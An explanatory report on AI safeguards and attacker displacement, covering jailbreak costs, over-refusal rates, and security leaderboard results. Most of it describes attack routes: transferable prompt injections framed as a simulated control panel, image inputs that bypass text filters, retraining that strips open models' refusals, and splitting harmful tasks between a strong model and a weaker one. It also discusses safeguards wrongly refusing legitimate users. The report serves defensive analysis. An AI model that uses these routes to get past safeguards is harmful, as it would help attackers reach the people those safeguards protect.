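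The developer's spending may still have been worthwhile. Few attackers have AISI's skills or could see OpenAI's classifier labels, so most would need more than seven hours, and the search may have removed jailbreaks that many of them would otherwise have found. The attacker's cost also depends on how many times people can use the jailbreak. A $700 jailbreak costs $7 per person if 100 people share it, but its finder pays the full $700 if the developer blocks it after one use. Detecting and fixing attacks quickly can therefore raise the cost per use even if new jailbreaks remain equally easy to find.

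In each round, developers pay for things such as bounties, staff and computing for automated attacks. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on its safeguards. Safeguards also add to the cost of every request, whether or not it is an attack. A company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay $237 million for the 2025 classifiers and about $10 million for the 2026 version, and the saving could pay for many more rounds.

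Safeguards sometimes block legitimate users by mistake. On a service with 100 million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 50,000 refusals, presumably almost all of them to people with no harmful purpose. A rate of 0.38% would mean 380,000, and the prototype's 44% would mean 44 million.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who these users are. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Fable 5's new classifier affects programmers debugging code. A rate that looks negligible for the whole service could be a daily obstacle for a toxicologist or security engineer.

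OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, and that this can inconvenience harmless users. It offers broader access to verified security researchers and life-science organisations. This makes false alarms less of a problem for those who qualify, but they must first prove who they are, which may be harder for students or independent researchers than for large companies.

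Developers can also choose to give up some safety for fewer refusals. When OpenAI tested biology questions without the additional classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests, down from 8.3% for GPT-5.5, but it gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the most dangerous requests, up from 4.2%. The two changes may have different causes, but reporting only one would misrepresent the new model.

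Anthropic and OpenAI both try to make mistaken blocks less disruptive for users. When Fable 5's classifiers stop a request, Anthropic passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8 and tells the user. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. A programmer with a simple bug may lose almost nothing, but a mistaken block still sets back one who needs the stronger model.

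## Where attackers go when one route is closed

After a successful repair, a developer should see the old attack fail more often and, on a live service, fewer people trying it. But those people may still want what the attack gave them and look for another way to get it, which criminologists call displacement. A fraudster who can no longer get a phishing email by disguising his request as a stage play could try another company's assistant. He could upload a photo of his request, in case the assistant checks images less carefully than text. Or he could ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, which no policy forbids, and add the false link himself. In each case the company would see the stage-play requests stop, just as it would if he had given up.

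### Moving to another model

Companies would have to compare records to find out whether attackers have moved to a rival. Suppose the number of accounts trying to get phishing emails from an assistant falls from 200 a week to 50 after a repair, while the number on a weaker rival rises from 100 to 220. On a third assistant, which is as hard to attack as the repaired one, the number rises by 20% over the same period, so the weaker rival would probably have reached 120 anyway. The 100 accounts above that level suggest that about two-thirds of the 150 attackers who left have moved there. If the weaker rival had only reached 120, the 150 would have given up or gone somewhere that isn't monitored. Matching payment details or reused prompts would be better evidence, because they could show that the accounts belong to the same people.

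No published study appears to track real attackers from one model to another in this way. Researchers have instead measured how easily attackers could switch models.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models from four companies. The researchers work with FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for another 500. They tested the attacks on harmful requests in five domains: cyberattacks, chemical threats, biological threats, radiological and nuclear threats, and explosive threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack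 on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half.

The table gives the results as of July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
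| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

In total, the researchers found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. The costs apply only to the random search, in which about one attack in 16 worked on Grok and one in 56 on Gemini. Of the attacks the expert chose, 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. The costs also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend.

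The $14,000 is a lower limit. A longer search that also failed would have produced a higher figure for the same models.

In a human-labelled sample, the automatic judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures as successes, so the counts are probably too low. The researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. But the gap between the models is too large for either problem to explain. The security vendor F5 (2026) also placed Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own security ranking.

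Timm and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and left out methods that adjust to a model's responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's experts could adapt their attacks and had inside information about the safeguards, and they found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6. The model can therefore resist 1,500 combinations of mostly public techniques and still fail against a skilled team with such access.

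Because of this difference, a person who relies on published techniques would probably find it much easier to switch to Grok 4.5 than to keep trying to break GPT-5.6, but a team as skilled as the institute's might not need to switch.

### Models with removable safeguards

A blocked attacker can also use an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to download and run. He can run it without a safeguard classifier, and he has no account to ban. His activity no longer appears in any company's records, so even the comparison of accounts described above would count him as having given up.

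Retraining can also remove the model's own refusals. Microsoft researchers undid the safety training of 15 small and medium-sized open models by retraining them on a single prompt, which asked for a fake news article that could cause panic. They rewarded the answers that carried out the request most directly. One model they examined in detail became more willing to help with every category of harm in a standard test, although the prompt concerned only one category.

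An open-weight substitute is usually less capable than a closed model. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

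Estimates differ on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag of its successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months as of October. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't establish that the gap has started to grow again. The AI newsletter Interconnects also notes that such comparisons often use simple standard setups instead of the specialised coding tools that models are trained to work with.

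CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. But a less capable model may still be good enough for attackers. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

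If open-weight models continue to catch up, safeguards on closed models will mainly delay attackers' access to the newest abilities. A delay of a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to find and fix vulnerable software. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time. The delay doesn't stop someone who wants a phishing email, since open models can already write one.

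### Injections that carry over by themselves

Agents built on many different models may read the same page, so an attacker who puts a prompt injection there may not have to do anything more to attack another model. An injection that one company has learned to block may still work on another company's agent.

After their public competition, Dziemian and colleagues tested how often this happens. They selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models from the competition and two others. The success rate was 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

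Attacks transferred much better from strong models to weak ones than from weak models to strong ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, 25% to 64% worked on weaker models, but only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and none worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry.

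The researchers suggest that an attack that beats a well-defended model has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, which other models share. The contest may also have exaggerated the effect. Participants could develop an attack on one model and adapt it for another, so some of the 44 attacks may have worked on several models before anyone tried them on Opus. Some failures were also due to chance, since attacks did not always work when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

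One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the planted text as the control panel of a simulated world. Together they worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. If one company fixes its model against this attack, the attacker can still use the same text on other companies' agents.

This gives developers a reason to share what they find. A company with a weak model would learn more from attacks on a stronger rival's model than the rival would learn in return. After the competition, however, the organisers gave each company only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. Only the British and American government institutes received the full set. A company could therefore fix every weakness revealed by the data it received and still be vulnerable to attacks that had already worked on a rival's model.

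These models date from 2025, and the latest ones may differ. Gray Swan has repeated its competition several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another developer's model.

### Another way into the same product

An attacker can also keep using the repaired product but switch to a different type of input. This is the easiest move for a developer to detect, because its own logs cover both routes. If accounts that used to send forbidden requests as text start uploading them as images, the attackers have switched routes. If those accounts close or send only ordinary requests, the attackers have probably given up, unless they opened new accounts or started splitting their requests into harmless parts.

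Products tend to gain new routes for attack over time, as Llama 3 did when it began to use tools. When a developer lets a text-only model read pictures, an attacker can put a forbidden request in a picture, and a filter that only reads typed text will miss it. Longer inputs let an attacker bury a request in more harmless material, which was enough to defeat some of Google's early probes. Tools bring in text from outside, and Timm and colleagues note that models sometimes treat what a tool returns as more authoritative than what the user types.

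Attackers in the prompt-injection competition succeeded more often by some routes than by others. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.9% of attempts succeeded in scenarios where the model called tools through text, and 16.2% succeeded where it operated a computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. The rates for Opus 4.5 were 0.6% and 1.1%. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, so differences in skill and effort may explain part of the gap. Three of the models could not process images, so nobody could attack them through the screen.

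A developer that adds a new input can easily overlook its effect if it keeps running the same test. Suppose 1% of attacks through text succeed, and the developer adds image input, through which 5% succeed. If half of all attempts now use images, the overall success rate is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%.

The text-only test still shows a 1% success rate, so the developer sees no change, even though attacks on the product succeed three times as often. If all the attackers switch to images, the success rate on the product rises to 5%.

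The number of possible combinations grows even faster. FAR.AI's list includes 21 additions that can strengthen a request, such as an invented persona. An attacker can include or omit each one, so adding another to the list would roughly double the number of combinations, which already exceeds 100 million. No developer can retest them all whenever the product changes, but a developer can resend every attack it has recorded through each new type of input, as an image, inside a long document or in a tool's output. Timm and colleagues also recommend filters that can read text in images and take the whole conversation into account.

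Even a new version with the same inputs can be stronger in one domain and weaker in another. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A developer that tested only biology would have seen a complete success, even though an attacker seeking help with hacking would have had no reason to switch to another model.

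### Splitting the task into harmless parts

Some harmful tasks consist of a difficult part that is harmless by itself and an easy part that is harmful. An attacker can complete such a task without jailbreaking any model, by giving the difficult part to a strong, well-defended model and the easy part to a weaker model that will do it.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with code that contains a deliberate security flaw, which someone might slip into a public software project to exploit later. The test used 100 programming tasks, each with three possible flaws. The strong model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote an ordinary program without being told about the flaw, and a weaker open model then edited the program to add it. GPT-4 judged whether the result worked and contained the flaw.

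The researchers also asked each model to do the whole task from one prompt, and to do both halves of the split task by itself. They needed these comparisons to tell whether any improvement came from splitting the task or from using two models.

| Weaker model | Alone, one prompt | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
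| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

Claude 3 Opus alone never produced the flawed code, because it nearly always refused. Splitting the task made little difference to Llama 2 70B's results until a stronger model did the difficult half. The benefit of this help varied greatly between models. Llama 2 13B was apparently too weak to make even the edit reliably, and Mixtral did only slightly better with help than without.

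For tasks with no obvious harmless part, Jones and colleagues had the weak model invent related but harmless problems, collected the strong model's solutions, and gave them to the weak model as examples. This also helped the weak model produce hacking scripts and manipulative social media posts.

The method matters more than the exact rates, because the models are now obsolete, a language model generated the programming tasks, and no security expert checked the results. The method doesn't depend on a flaw in the strong model's safety training. Today's open-weight models are much more capable and can do more of the work, so an attacker who uses one may need a closed model only for the hardest steps.

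This kind of attack is hard to handle in a break-fix cycle. A red team that judges each answer separately would mark every answer from the strong model as safe and find nothing to fix. Training the model to refuse the harmless half would also make it refuse ordinary programmers who ask for the same thing.

Developers also have trouble telling whether attackers have given up or started splitting their tasks, because the forbidden requests disappear either way. A developer could look for accounts that used to send such requests and now send harmless ones that could be parts of one task. It could also compare malicious code found elsewhere with its model's past answers. But if an attacker uses two companies' models, each company sees only the requests sent to its own model, and if he runs the weaker model on his own computer, no company sees the harmful requests.

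### What a move costs the attacker

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. In its account, the attacker keeps trying until he finds a model weak enough to break, settles for something less harmful, or attracts the attention of security staff. This is plausible, but FAR.AI offers no data on what real attackers do.

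One real case suggests that some attackers don't give up at the first refusal. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's summary of an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, reports that cells of the terrorist group Boko Haram have trained one another to jailbreak AI models. The case doesn't show how many other attackers do give up, or whether the group switched models when one became harder to use.

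Many attackers probably won't move, or will achieve less if they do. Switching to a new model may require another account, different techniques and more time, and each failed attempt gives a developer another chance to notice. Running a large open-weight model also takes technical skill and either expensive hardware or rented computers. Dividing a task requires enough knowledge to see which parts are harmless and to put the answers together correctly. A novice who needs the model's help because he lacks that knowledge may not manage it.

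A repair can therefore prevent harm even if most attackers find another route. If a share *m* of the blocked attackers move successfully, and the new route is *u* times as useful to them as the old one, the share of the harm that remains is

*m* × *u*.

In the invented comparison of accounts, about two-thirds of the blocked attackers moved to a weaker model. If that model is half as useful to them (*u* = 0.5), a third of the harm remains. For phishing emails, *u* may be close to 1 because many models can write them equally well, so about two-thirds of the harm would remain. For finding new vulnerabilities in well-tested software, *u* could be much lower until open-weight models catch up. The formula leaves out the chance that attackers will find a better route than the one they lost, in which case *u* would be greater than 1.

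The public competitions could provide a first estimate of *m*, because participants are free to switch between models. The organisers could record who gives up on a model after a failed attack and who then tries the same goal on another. But participants attack for prizes and with permission, so switching is less risky for them than for a criminal. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the organisers also hid the models' names, so participants could not choose a model by its reputation.

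When attackers switch to another model, the effect also depends on whom the attack harms. If someone jailbreaks a model to write a phishing email, the victim is usually a stranger. One company's strong safeguards don't help that person if the attacker can get an equally good email from another model. With prompt injection, the victim is often the agent's own user. Attackers who turn to weaker agents then have to find other victims, so fixing an agent still protects the people who use it.
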